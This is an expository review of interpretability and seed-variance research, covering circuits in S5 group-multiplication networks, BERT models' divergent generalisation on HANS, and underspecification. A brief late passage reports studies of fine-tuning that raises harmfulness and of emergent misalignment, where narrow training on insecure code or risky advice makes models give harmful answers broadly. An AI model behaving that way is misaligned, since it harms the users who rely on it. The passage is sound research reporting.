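Chughtai and colleagues believed that their S5 networks all multiplied matrices, whichever representations they had learned. Stander and colleagues used the same architecture and task to train 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6. They concluded that the networks use cosets to rule out wrong answers, and multiply no matrices except the 1×1 matrices of the sign representation.

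### Neurons that respond to cosets

A coset in S5 is the set you get by multiplying every element of a subgroup by a fixed element, whereas in modular addition you add a fixed number. For example, the 60 even permutations form a subgroup, and multiplying them all by a single swap gives its other coset, the 60 odd permutations. Because order matters in S5, multiplying a subgroup on the left can give a different set from multiplying it on the right.

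Each neuron in these networks adds a number that depends on the left permutation to a number that depends on the right one, then applies ReLU. In one kind of sign neuron, the left permutation contributes 1 if it is even and −1 if it is odd, and the right permutation does the reverse. If both are even or both are odd, the numbers cancel. If the left one is even and the right one is odd, they add up to 2 and the neuron fires. If the left one is odd and the right one is even, they add up to −2, which ReLU turns into zero. The product is therefore odd whenever the neuron fires, but it can be even or odd when the neuron outputs zero. A second neuron with the signs reversed fires in the other case where the product is odd.

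This works because the cosets of two permutations determine the coset of their product. The only other subgroups of S5 with this property are the whole group and the identity alone, so the remaining neurons use two related subgroups at once. Stander and colleagues give the example of H1, the 24 permutations that leave the first object in place, and H5, the 24 that leave the fifth in place. If the objects are books on a shelf, such a neuron tests whether two steps together move the book in place 1 to place 5. They do if the earlier step moves that book to some place i and the later step moves the book in place i to place 5.

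| Place i | Earlier step moves the book in place 1 to place i | Later step moves the book in place i to place 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

The permutations that send the book in place 1 to a particular place make up one coset of H1, and those that bring the book from a particular place to place 5 make up one coset of H5. The neuron adds one number from each column. The total is zero exactly when both numbers come from the same row, which means the book ends up in place 5. Of the 25 combinations, ten have a positive total and make the neuron fire. The neuron is silent for the five that total zero and also for the ten with a negative total, so other neurons have to make up for this ambiguity.

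Suppose the earlier step swaps the books in places 1 and 2, and the later step swaps those in places 2 and 3. The earlier step contributes 2, and the later step contributes 4 because it doesn't move the book in place 5. The neuron fires, and its output weights lower the logits of the 24 permutations that would move the first book to place 5. With neurons for all 25 combinations of starting and finishing place, a network can rule out every wrong answer, because each one puts at least two books in the wrong place.

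### Evidence for the coset account

Stander and colleagues first noticed the pattern when they plotted one neuron's values before ReLU, which clustered at a few levels matching the cosets of a subgroup with 20 elements. S5 has only 156 subgroups and S6 has 1,455, so they could compare every neuron with every subgroup. They scored each pairing by adding up the variance of the neuron's values within each coset and dividing by the total variance. A score of zero means the values are constant on every coset. For a subgroup with five cosets, a score below 1 means the cosets account for more than 80 per cent of the variance. Over 99.2 per cent of the neurons scored below 1 for some subgroup, and most scored far lower. In the median S5 network, 104 of the 128 neurons scored below 0.00001.

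Removing the neurons that scored 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks and lowered it to 99 and 98 per cent in the other two. This was a mild test because few neurons scored that high. A stricter test removed every neuron that scored above 0.0000001. The median network lost 42 neurons and still had perfect accuracy, but many others failed.

Stander and colleagues became confident in their account only after a series of interventions. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated those interventions on networks that add modulo 53.

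| Change | S5: accuracy | S5: loss | Modulo 53: accuracy | Modulo 53: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 0.000002 | 99.55% | 0.071 |
| Swap the two embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse the sign of the left embedding | 0% | 22.4 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 0.000002 | 99.69% | 0.066 |
| Replace ReLU by absolute value | 100% | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
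| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.78 |

The S5 results fit the coset account. The two embeddings carry different information, so swapping them reduces accuracy to about chance. Reversing the sign of one embedding stops their values from cancelling, but reversing both does no harm. Noise that raises the totals does more damage than noise that lowers them, because it activates inactive neurons. With absolute values, a neuron is inactive only when its total is zero, so inactivity is no longer ambiguous.

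Addition modulo 53 has no useful cosets because 53 is prime. Every intervention still had an effect in the same direction as on S5. This success is therefore only weak evidence for the coset account, although opposite results could have counted strongly against it. A defender of the account might reply that networks trained on addition modulo 53 use approximate cosets, but then the interventions cannot distinguish exact cosets from approximate ones.

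### The case against matrix multiplication

Stander and colleagues accept that the logits correlate with characters and that removing the parts of the network that carry the representations ruins performance, but they explain both findings differently. They also searched the embeddings for look-up tables of matrices and the neurons for matrix products, and found neither, except for the sign representation.

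The removal experiments favour neither account, because the weights that carry the representations also carry the cosets.

Counting cosets can explain the correlation with characters. If every coset neuron responded equally strongly whenever its test failed, a candidate answer would lose the same amount for each book it puts in the wrong place, so its score would rise with the number of books in the right place. That is also the number of books that stay in place when one applies the candidate and then undoes the correct answer. The standard character is this number minus one, so a network that only counted cosets could produce logits that correlate perfectly with it. Stander and colleagues prove a more general result for subgroups whose cosets involve only one representation besides the trivial one.

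Stander and colleagues explain the apparent look-up tables in a similar way. A function that is constant on the cosets of H1 can contain only the trivial and standard representations, so coset neurons would appear to store standard matrices. But the cosets of most subgroups allow several representations, and the neurons still ended up with only one. Stander and colleagues say they cannot explain this pattern, which Chughtai and colleagues had observed, so the coset account is incomplete.

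They also cite findings that matrix multiplication does not predict, such as the concentration on cosets and the improvement with absolute values. Another is that the output weights of neurons that responded to the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81. The average was close to zero for neurons that used different but related subgroups, even though these neurons often shared a representation.

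Their last argument is that subgroups and representations do not match one to one, since S5 has 156 subgroups but only seven irreducible representations. Neurons for one ten-element subgroup used one of the two five-dimensional representations in some runs and the other in different runs. Chughtai and colleagues would count these as different circuits, whereas Stander and colleagues say that they behave identically. If they do behave identically, some of the variation between seeds would disappear. But functions built from different irreducible representations are uncorrelated, so the two sets of neurons cannot produce the same values and are alike only in being constant on the same cosets.

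### Vectors that a representation permutes

Wu and colleagues trained another 100 networks on S5 and found a structure that connects the two accounts. The matrices of a representation ρ can permute a set of vectors, which they call a ρ-set. For instance, one three-dimensional representation of S4 permutes the four corners of a tetrahedron, and Wu and colleagues recovered this tetrahedron from the weights of a trained network. For the standard representation of S5, the set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, v₁ to v₅, one for each object that S5 permutes.

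In a ρ-set circuit, all the neurons share one more vector, u. If the earlier step moves the book in place 1 to place i, its matrix turns v₁ into vᵢ, and the step contributes the dot product of u and vᵢ (the sum of the products of their coordinates). The later step contributes a dot product with the opposite sign, and the two cancel when both use the same one of the five vectors. If the dot products of u with the five vectors are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the result is exactly the H1 and H5 neuron in the table above.

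Both earlier groups had therefore identified real properties of individual neurons. Wu and colleagues prove that the numbers one permutation contributes to a neuron have this form exactly when they come from a single irreducible representation and are constant on cosets. Neither property implies the other. The standard character comes from a single representation but is not constant on cosets. A function that is 1 on one coset and 0 elsewhere is constant on cosets but always includes the trivial representation as well.

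The new account also explains how the neurons work together. A complete circuit for the standard representation has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors, and the pairs have equal total weight. Any wrong answer is what would result from rearranging the books between the two steps. If tᵢ is the dot product of u and vᵢ, and the rearrangement moves the book in place i to place d(i), the formula that Wu and colleagues give reduces to a penalty proportional to

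|t₁ − t_d(1)| + |t₂ − t_d(2)| + … + |t₅ − t_d(5)|.

The penalty is zero for the correct answer. With the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, swapping the books in places 1 and 2 gives a penalty of 2 + 2 = 4, while swapping those in places 1 and 5 gives 8 + 8 = 16. The standard character has the same value for every swap, and it accounts for only 53 per cent of the variance in these penalties over all 120 candidates. Chughtai and colleagues attributed the variance that characters left unexplained to ReLU neurons multiplying imperfectly, but part of it may come from a circuit that is working correctly.

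The formula also explains the effect of replacing ReLU with absolute value. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the x/2 terms cancel across a complete circuit, so the replacement just doubles the logits. Doubling the logits roughly squares the loss when the loss is very small. The square of the original S5 loss is about 4 × 10⁻¹², within a factor of about ten of the loss Stander and colleagues measured after the replacement.

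Wu and colleagues use the size of the ρ-sets to explain why networks learn the standard representation more often than standard-sign. A complete circuit for a set of n vectors needs n² neurons.

| Representation of S5 | Vectors in the smallest set | Neurons in a complete circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5 | 25 |
| One five-dimensional | 6 | 36 |
| Standard-sign | 10 | 100 |
| The other five-dimensional | 10 | 100 |
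| Six-dimensional | 20 | 400 |

Wu and colleagues print 12 vectors for the second five-dimensional representation, but the subgroup they list beside it implies 10. They report that the order of these set sizes matches how often Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned each representation. The six-dimensional representation would need 400 neurons, which may be why no feed-forward network with 128 neurons learned it. But the neuron counts can't be the whole explanation. One of those networks learned the sign, standard, standard-sign and one five-dimensional representation. Together these would take at least 161 neurons, so at least one of the network's circuits must have been incomplete.

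### Testing an explanation by proof

The interventions were inconclusive, so Wu and colleagues tested the explanations with compact proofs. A compact proof uses an explanation of a network to guarantee the network's minimum accuracy with less computation than trying every input. The proof has four steps.

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate its margin for each pair of inputs.
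3. Calculate a limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than that limit. The real network must answer these correctly.

A poor explanation produces an idealised network that is far from the real one, which weakens the guarantee but never makes it false. The compact proof takes time proportional to the square of the group's size, whereas trying every pair takes time proportional to the cube. The proof is faster partly because an ideal ρ-set network has the same margin for every pair of inputs, so the program can check one pair instead of 14,400. On average, the proof took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair.

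The ρ-set explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the 100 networks. The coset explanation guaranteed 0 per cent for every network, because it does not specify which values a neuron assigns to the cosets or how its output weights vary, and the proof has to assume the worst about both. The matrix explanation was no more useful, because it does not specify how the ReLU neurons multiply. Wu and colleagues note that a guarantee of zero is only weak evidence against an explanation, since they may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions when they turned the coset explanation into a proof.

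Of the other 55 networks, 45 visibly departed from the ρ-set account, and their average guarantee was almost zero. In some of them, the vector u differed from neuron to neuron. These networks also had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training settled on a worse solution. Others lacked neurons for some pairs of vectors, and Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate an integral, as in modular addition. The remaining ten networks appeared to fit the account but had weaker guarantees. Departures were about as common on S4 (48 per cent) and more common on A5 (78 per cent).

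All 100 S5 networks had the same design and training examples, and their average accuracy was 100 per cent. In all of them, the neurons used single representations and were constant on cosets, so they would all count as the same under either earlier description. The differences in how their neurons combine are better evidence of real variety between seeds than the dispute over matrices and cosets. But the networks in which u varies perform worse than the others when measured by loss.

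### Several explanations for one network

More than one explanation may pass the tests researchers normally use, however carefully they apply them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a given standard. They studied networks small enough for an almost exhaustive search. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

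Méloux and colleagues first searched a network for circuits, trying every combination of neurons and connections and keeping those that still computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then listed the ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with its activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

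Another search started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. An algorithm passed if intervening on those neurons changed the network's output exactly as the corresponding change to the algorithm would. Both algorithms passed, and the search found 159 ways of matching their steps to neurons.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one interpretation in the first search, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match in the second. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s.

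These counts probably exaggerate the problem for group composition. XOR has only four input combinations, apart from added noise, so many circuits can reproduce it. The counts also treat the same algorithm in different neurons as separate explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as gates were added, up to about four. A task with 14,400 questions and 120 possible answers should narrow the choice much further. Still, the accuracy of a partial network and the effects of interventions failed to single out an explanation, and Stander and colleagues relied on similar standards.

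Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts a network's behaviour and allows people to control it. Physicists, for instance, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Uniqueness matters more for universality, because comparing the algorithms of two networks requires knowing which algorithm each one runs. If one network meets the standard for two algorithms, two networks that work the same way can appear to differ because researchers tested each for a different algorithm.

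### From shared cosets to a shared algorithm

The second premise of the argument from divergence requires different networks to work differently. The dispute over matrices and cosets cannot support that premise, because Stander and colleagues disagreed with Chughtai and colleagues about the same kind of network. Under the ρ-set explanation, the seed still affects which representations a network learns. A network that uses the standard representation has sets of five vectors, while one that uses standard-sign needs sets of at least ten.

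An explanation that is too general can also make networks seem more alike than they are. McCracken and colleagues claim to have established universality between modular addition and permutation groups. They argue that approximate cosets generalise exact ones, and that Stander and colleagues had found coset circuits in permutation networks. But all of Wu and colleagues' S5 networks had coset neurons, and 45 of those networks still departed from the ρ-set mechanism. Finding coset neurons in two networks therefore doesn't show that they run the same algorithm.

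Researchers have extended the coset account to dihedral groups, the symmetry groups of regular polygons. McCracken, Wei and colleagues, in *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*, report that neurons in these networks also concentrate on exact or approximate cosets. *Deep neural networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication* makes the stronger claim that feed-forward networks and transformers "universally learn" versions of one algorithm. In this algorithm, individual neurons pick out exact or approximate cosets. Sets of neurons each solve a smaller problem, which takes the form of a Cayley graph, a diagram that connects the elements of a group by repeated steps. The output layer adds up the results. The number of smaller problems grows only logarithmically, as the number of frequencies does in modular addition.

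Networks may agree at one of these levels and differ at another. In *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure*, McCracken, Ayestas Hilgert and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained on groups whose elements are lists of numbers added modulo a prime. The neurons in these networks respond only to exact cosets, whereas networks trained on dihedral groups also use approximate ones. Both kinds of network could still be described as dividing a problem into parts and combining the results.

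The dihedral paper presents its findings as a step towards proving that networks divide and conquer every group multiplication task. The broadest version of this idea would be hard to refute, because all three explanations of the S5 networks fit it. In each, the network solves partial problems and adds up their contributions to the logits, though the explanations differ on how it solves them. A useful test of universality would need to be as specific as the ρ-set account, which described the partial problems and the weights that solve them closely enough for some accurate networks to fail.

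## Fine-tuned BERT models that agree on the test set and differ beyond it

English, unlike modular addition, has too many possible inputs to test a network on all of them. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 BERT models that differed only in their random seed. The models' accuracies differed by at most 1.2 percentage points on sentences like those in the training data, but ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent on one simple kind of unfamiliar sentence.

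### One hundred runs from the same pretrained weights

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018 after pretraining it on a large amount of ordinary text. Developers fine-tune it for a particular task by adding a small classifier on top and continuing training on labelled examples. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times on the same examples, changing only the classifier's random starting weights and the order of the examples. These 100 models therefore started with nearly all their weights in common, whereas the networks in the arithmetic experiments mostly started from different random weights.

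The task was natural language inference. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. The training examples came from MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs in several genres.

On 9,815 MNLI pairs not used in training, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. They also made largely the same mistakes. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1 per cent of the pairs. If their mistakes were unrelated, two models of this accuracy would agree on only about 72 per cent. All 100 models were right about 6,526 pairs and all were wrong about 526.

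### Sentences on which shared words mislead

In MNLI, a hypothesis that reuses the words of the premise usually follows from it. A model can therefore score well by looking for shared words and ignoring grammar. This shortcut wrongly labels "The lawyer visited the doctor" as following from "The doctor visited the lawyer".

HANS is a dataset of sentence pairs designed to detect this shortcut and two narrower ones. One is to accept any hypothesis that is an unbroken run of words from the premise, and the other is to accept any hypothesis that is a complete grammatical unit within the premise, such as a clause. For each shortcut, HANS has one category of pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer and one where it gives the wrong answer. A model that always follows the shortcut scores 100 per cent in the first category and zero in the second. Guessing scores 50 per cent, because HANS combines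 "contradiction" and "neutral" into a single label.

In five of the six categories, the models' scores were fairly similar. Every model scored at least 93 per cent in the categories where the shortcuts give the right answer. Where the two narrower shortcuts give the wrong answer, the models scored only 1 to 14 per cent in one category and 3 to 24 per cent in the other. In the remaining category, which contains five constructions where shared words mislead, scores ranged from 5 to 55 per cent.

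| Construction | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge near the poet saw the nurse. | The nurse saw the poet. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The poet thanked the banker whom the tourist met. | The banker thanked the tourist. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
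| Two nouns joined by "and" | The nurse saw the judge and the tourist. | The judge saw the tourist. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | The senator was helped by the manager. | The senator helped the manager. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The category averages do not show some of the variation. In one of the stable categories, scores ranged from 14 to 70 per cent on pairs such as "Unless the senator ran, the professor praised the doctor" and "The senator ran".

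Even the best model was only slightly better than guessing in the overlap category as a whole, and all the models failed on passives. So the models differ in how much they rely on the shortcut, but none has mastered the grammar involved. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training has many local minima, which are settings of the weights that no small change can improve. If many of these minima are equally easy to reach, the starting weights and the order of the examples determine which one a run ends in.

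### Straight lines between models

If that explanation is right, models that resist the shortcut and models that follow it may lie in separate regions of low loss. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for such regions among the same 100 models. They took the weights of two models, θ_A and θ_B, and mixed them:

θ(α) = αθ_A + (1−α)θ_B.

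As α increases from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from model B to model A. If the loss does not rise along the way, the two models have linear mode connectivity, where a "mode" is a trained solution with low loss. If the loss does rise, there is a barrier between them, and its height is the largest amount by which the mixture's loss exceeds the average of the two models' losses, weighted by the same α. For example, if the two models have losses of 0.40 and 0.44 and the halfway mixture has a loss of 0.50, the barrier is at least 0.08 high, because the average of the two losses is 0.42.

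Juneja and colleagues compared the five models that did best in the overlap category with the five that did worst. The loss stayed low on the line between two models from the same set, but rose between models from different sets. They then measured the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between each pair of models, using 512 MNLI examples. A clustering method sorted the 100 models into groups of 88 and 12 using only these measurements, with no HANS sentences. The larger group averaged 30.1 per cent on the overlap pairs and the smaller group 9.6 per cent.

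Although the smaller group scored worse on overlap, its models tended to do better on pairs where the hypothesis is a complete clause of the premise but does not follow from it. Juneja and colleagues infer that these models treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. Such a model cannot use a shortcut that depends on recognising clauses, so it avoids the resulting mistakes. The larger group recognises more of the sentence's structure and sometimes draws the wrong conclusion from it. This pattern is better evidence of two strategies than the gap in overlap scores, which could also arise if one group were worse overall.

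The barriers are also unlikely to come from differences in neuron order, which can make equivalent networks look different. When Juneja and colleagues searched for a reordering that would match the models better, the search returned the original order, as one would expect of models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights.

When the same analysis was repeated on 100 BERT models fine-tuned to recognise duplicate questions, the models again formed two groups. During training, some models near the boundary moved towards the larger group, while models near the centre of either group settled further into it, so the groups behaved like attractors. However, the two groups' average scores on a test with rearranged words differed by only 1.2 points (43.6 against 42.4). On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, only one of 48 models stood apart.

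### Differences in the last layers

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) used stitching to find where in the network the models differ. Stitching runs the early layers of one model and passes the result directly to the later layers of another. If the combined model still works, the two models represent the sentence in compatible ways at that point.

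They used the ten best and ten worst of the 100 models on the overlap category, and measured the accuracy of each combination on MNLI. Joining two models at an early layer barely reduced accuracy, whichever groups they came from. When the first model supplied more than three quarters of the layers, combinations of a good and a bad model became much less accurate, but combinations within a group still worked. This version of BERT has 12 layers, so the representations became incompatible only in about the last three.

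Brown and colleagues conclude that all the models build generally useful features in their early layers and differ in how their final layers use them. If so, the divergence is stronger evidence against universal circuits than against universal features. But the early layers started out identical, so their compatibility is weak evidence that training converges on the same features. The experiment also measured accuracy only on MNLI. Testing the stitched models on HANS would show whether the last layers of a good model can avoid the shortcut when their input comes from a bad one.

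### Two strategies or a range

Dividing the models into two kinds may be misleading. Scores in the overlap category had a standard deviation of about 12 points across all models and 11 within the larger group. The group averages and spreads imply that group membership accounts for only about 29 per cent of the variance in these scores. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship is continuous, since members of the larger group near the boundary behave a little more like the smaller group.

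Juneja and colleagues also easily found curved paths connecting the two regions, along which the MNLI loss stays almost constant. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining. It did considerably better on the overlap pairs, and its runs formed no clear groups, although the barriers between them were about as high. Training BERT's classifier alone before fine-tuning the whole model also removed most of the grouping. The two groups may therefore be peculiar to BERT under ordinary fine-tuning.

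A more sceptical reading is that the models differ mainly by chance on sentences near a decision boundary, where a tiny change in the logits alters the answer. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, found that chance explains most of the variation between runs in ordinary tests. Jordan trained an image classifier 60,000 times and split its test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 percentage points. If each run got each image right or wrong independently, with a probability set by the image's difficulty, accuracy would have a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the 0.149 observed.

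The same was largely true of the BERT model that McCoy and colleagues used when Jordan fine-tuned it 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases. Test accuracy across the fine-tuned models had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but Jordan estimated that genuine differences between the models accounted for a standard deviation of only 0.21. For a larger version of BERT, the corresponding figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so almost all the variation was genuine.

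Independent mistakes cannot explain how much the models' HANS scores vary. Even on a set of 1,000 sentence pairs, such mistakes would produce a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points, but the actual figure was 17 points for pairs with swapped subjects and objects. Jordan also found that genuine differences between models were much larger on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. Among 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs, the estimated standard deviation was 0.034 points for ordinary photographs and 0.257 for sketches.

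A sceptic could reply that the mistakes on HANS are not independent. Pairs with the same construction differ only in their words, so a slight change in how readily a model answers "entailment" could flip hundreds of them at once. This has some support, since Juneja and colleagues found that, for each shortcut, models that scored higher where it misleads scored lower where it gives the right answer. But a general reluctance to answer "entailment" would improve scores on all the misleading pairs, while the group of 12 did worse on shared words and better on clauses. The models must therefore differ in at least two ways. The evidence fits a broad range of behaviour, with a fairly distinct minority at one end, better than it fits pure noise or two uniform types.

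### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the general problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that perform about equally well on new data from the same source as the training data. A system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations has the same difficulty. For example, x + y = 10 is satisfied by x = 5, y = 5 and by x = 9, y = 1. Both solutions give the same value of x + y, but x − y is 0 for the first and 8 for the second.

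Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of training data that contain a useful shortcut. Some skin-cancer classifiers, for example, relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious patches. The marks helped predict the diagnosis in the training data, so using them made a model more accurate. Here D'Amour and colleagues would expect models trained with different seeds to share the same defect. When the training procedure is underspecified, the defect varies from model to model.

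HANS seems to contain both kinds of failure. All 100 models failed on passives, which suggests that something in BERT or its training data leads every run to the same mistake. The results for swapped subjects and objects varied enormously, so models did not have to use the shortcut there. Avoiding it did not reduce accuracy on MNLI, where the larger of the two groups averaged 84.4 per cent and the smaller 83.9.

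The half-point gap means that the two groups were only nearly equal even on MNLI. Test accuracy is still a poor way to identify the better models in practice, though a large enough test set could in principle have helped. D'Amour and colleagues took five copies of a larger BERT, each pretrained from a different seed, and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. The rankings of the resulting 100 models on MNLI and HANS were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. Results on most of the other stress tests (evaluations on deliberately difficult or altered inputs) were also only weakly related to MNLI accuracy and to one another, so a model that resists one shortcut may still follow another.

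The same problem occurs outside language. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models to predict kidney injury from hospital records, using three types of network and five random seeds for each. The models performed similarly on ordinary records. When the researchers shifted the recorded time of day and removed some laboratory tests, performance fell and varied more between models. Some had evidently relied more than others on hospital routines.

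The BERT models are weaker evidence for the argument from divergence than they first appear to be. They perform equally well on MNLI, but some resist the shortcut better than others. If the task is to judge inferences in English, they do not solve it equally well, and the difference appears once the test includes sentences on which the shortcut fails. Clock and pizza networks, by contrast, correctly answer every possible question in their task.

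Researchers also know much less about how the BERT models work than about the modular addition networks, whose circuits they have traced. Line and stitching tests can detect a difference between the BERT models using MNLI data alone, but they do not identify the strategies. The descriptions "syntactic" and "word-overlap" come entirely from the models' answers to test sentences, and nobody has traced the circuits that produce those answers. Two models with the same HANS score might still reach it in different ways.

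### Seeds in newer language models

Later studies still find the effect, although its size depends heavily on the model, the training data and the test. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) introduces a measure of how consistently models with different seeds answer individual questions, since similar overall scores can hide disagreements. It reports significant variation in both this measure and ordinary scores on two standard collections of language tasks.

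The closest recent parallel to the BERT result comes from speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned Granite-Speech-2B, a language model that transcribes speech, on 460 hours of clear audiobook recordings, using six seeds and the same starting weights each time. The rate of wrongly transcribed words varied by only 0.04 percentage points on new audiobook recordings, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a more varied collection of recordings. The seed with the lowest error on audiobooks had the highest error on Common Voice. A version with four times as many parameters showed the same pattern across three seeds, with a range of 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

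The seed also changed how unequally the model treated different groups of speakers. For Black speakers, who had the highest error rate, that rate varied by 4.68 points between seeds. Ginjala and colleagues compared the effect of the seed with the effect of changing how much the model compresses audio. With 460 hours of training data, the seed caused more variation than compression in 23 of 30 fairness comparisons. With 960 hours, which included more difficult recordings, it did so in only six.

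McCoy and colleagues had proposed more varied training data as one remedy for BERT. The speech results are consistent with that proposal and suggest that quantity alone may not be enough. Increasing the clear speech from 100 to 460 hours made the fairness measure vary more between seeds. Ginjala and colleagues had only six seeds, so they could not confidently separate the effects of variety and quantity.

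Other models have been much more consistent. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on worked mathematics problems using three random seeds. At the end of training, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.2 points on a mathematics test, 0.4 on coding, 0.9 on difficult science questions and 1.6 on following instructions. This is evidence against large differences in general ability, but it doesn't rule out the kind of difference that HANS revealed, because a broad benchmark may contain few questions on which two strategies give different answers.

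The pretrained model may determine how much the fine-tuning seed affects generalisation. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) studied small transformers that learned about the positions of cities. They fine-tuned the models on a geometry task using cities within the same region, then tested them on combinations of cities from different regions. They repeated the fine-tuning with 14 seeds for each of seven models pretrained from different seeds. Models that generalised well or badly usually did so whatever the fine-tuning seed, and only borderline models varied much. This would fit the contrast between BERT and RoBERTa if BERT's pretraining left it borderline for syntax.

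Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has little to do with the training examples. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned each of several models with five seeds and measured how often they gave harmful answers. Harmfulness increased in every case, but the amount depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness scores of a Llama model with one billion parameters ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 after the same fine-tuning. Randomness in how the model generates its answers may account for part of this range.

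A more dramatic case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in many other situations. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This effect recurs reliably, unlike the varied results on HANS, even though the training examples do not determine how the model should answer those questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that it appears across model families, sizes and methods of fine-tuning, although researchers still disagree about its cause.

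In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, using different learning-rate schedules. They hoped to find a run that fitted the advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no clear example. The runs may all have reached the same minimum, or different minima that cause the same problem. The experiment did not vary the seed, so it does not measure how much the severity of misalignment varies between seeds. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that training reaches general misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to the training topic. If that is right, changing the seed may seldom be enough to avoid general misalignment.

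## Shared and unshared features in language models trained from different seeds

The 100 BERT models started from the same pretrained weights, so they could only diverge during fine-tuning. Language models trained from scratch with different seeds start from different weights, and small ones can learn different grammar rules from the same data. It is harder to tell whether larger models learn different features, because running the usual feature-finding tool twice on the same model produces different lists of features.

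### Two grammar rules that fit the same examples

English speakers turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into a question by moving "does" to the front. Two rules produce this result. A linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, and a hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The hierarchical rule correctly gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

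In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers from scratch on questions for which the hierarchical and linear rules give the same answer. They used 50 seeds for each version of the training data, and every model scored 100 per cent on new questions of this kind. They then tested the models on questions where always following the hierarchical rule scores 100 per cent and always following the linear rule scores zero.

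Which rule the models learned depended heavily on a second task, copying sentences. In some of these sentences, a clause interrupts the main clause, like "who doesn't sing" in the example. Copying them gives the model practice in connecting a subject with a distant verb, though it doesn't show how to form a question. Without such sentences, none of the 50 models learned the hierarchical rule. When every copied sentence was of this kind, the models strongly favoured the hierarchical rule. When the data mixed both kinds, some seeds led to one rule and some to the other.

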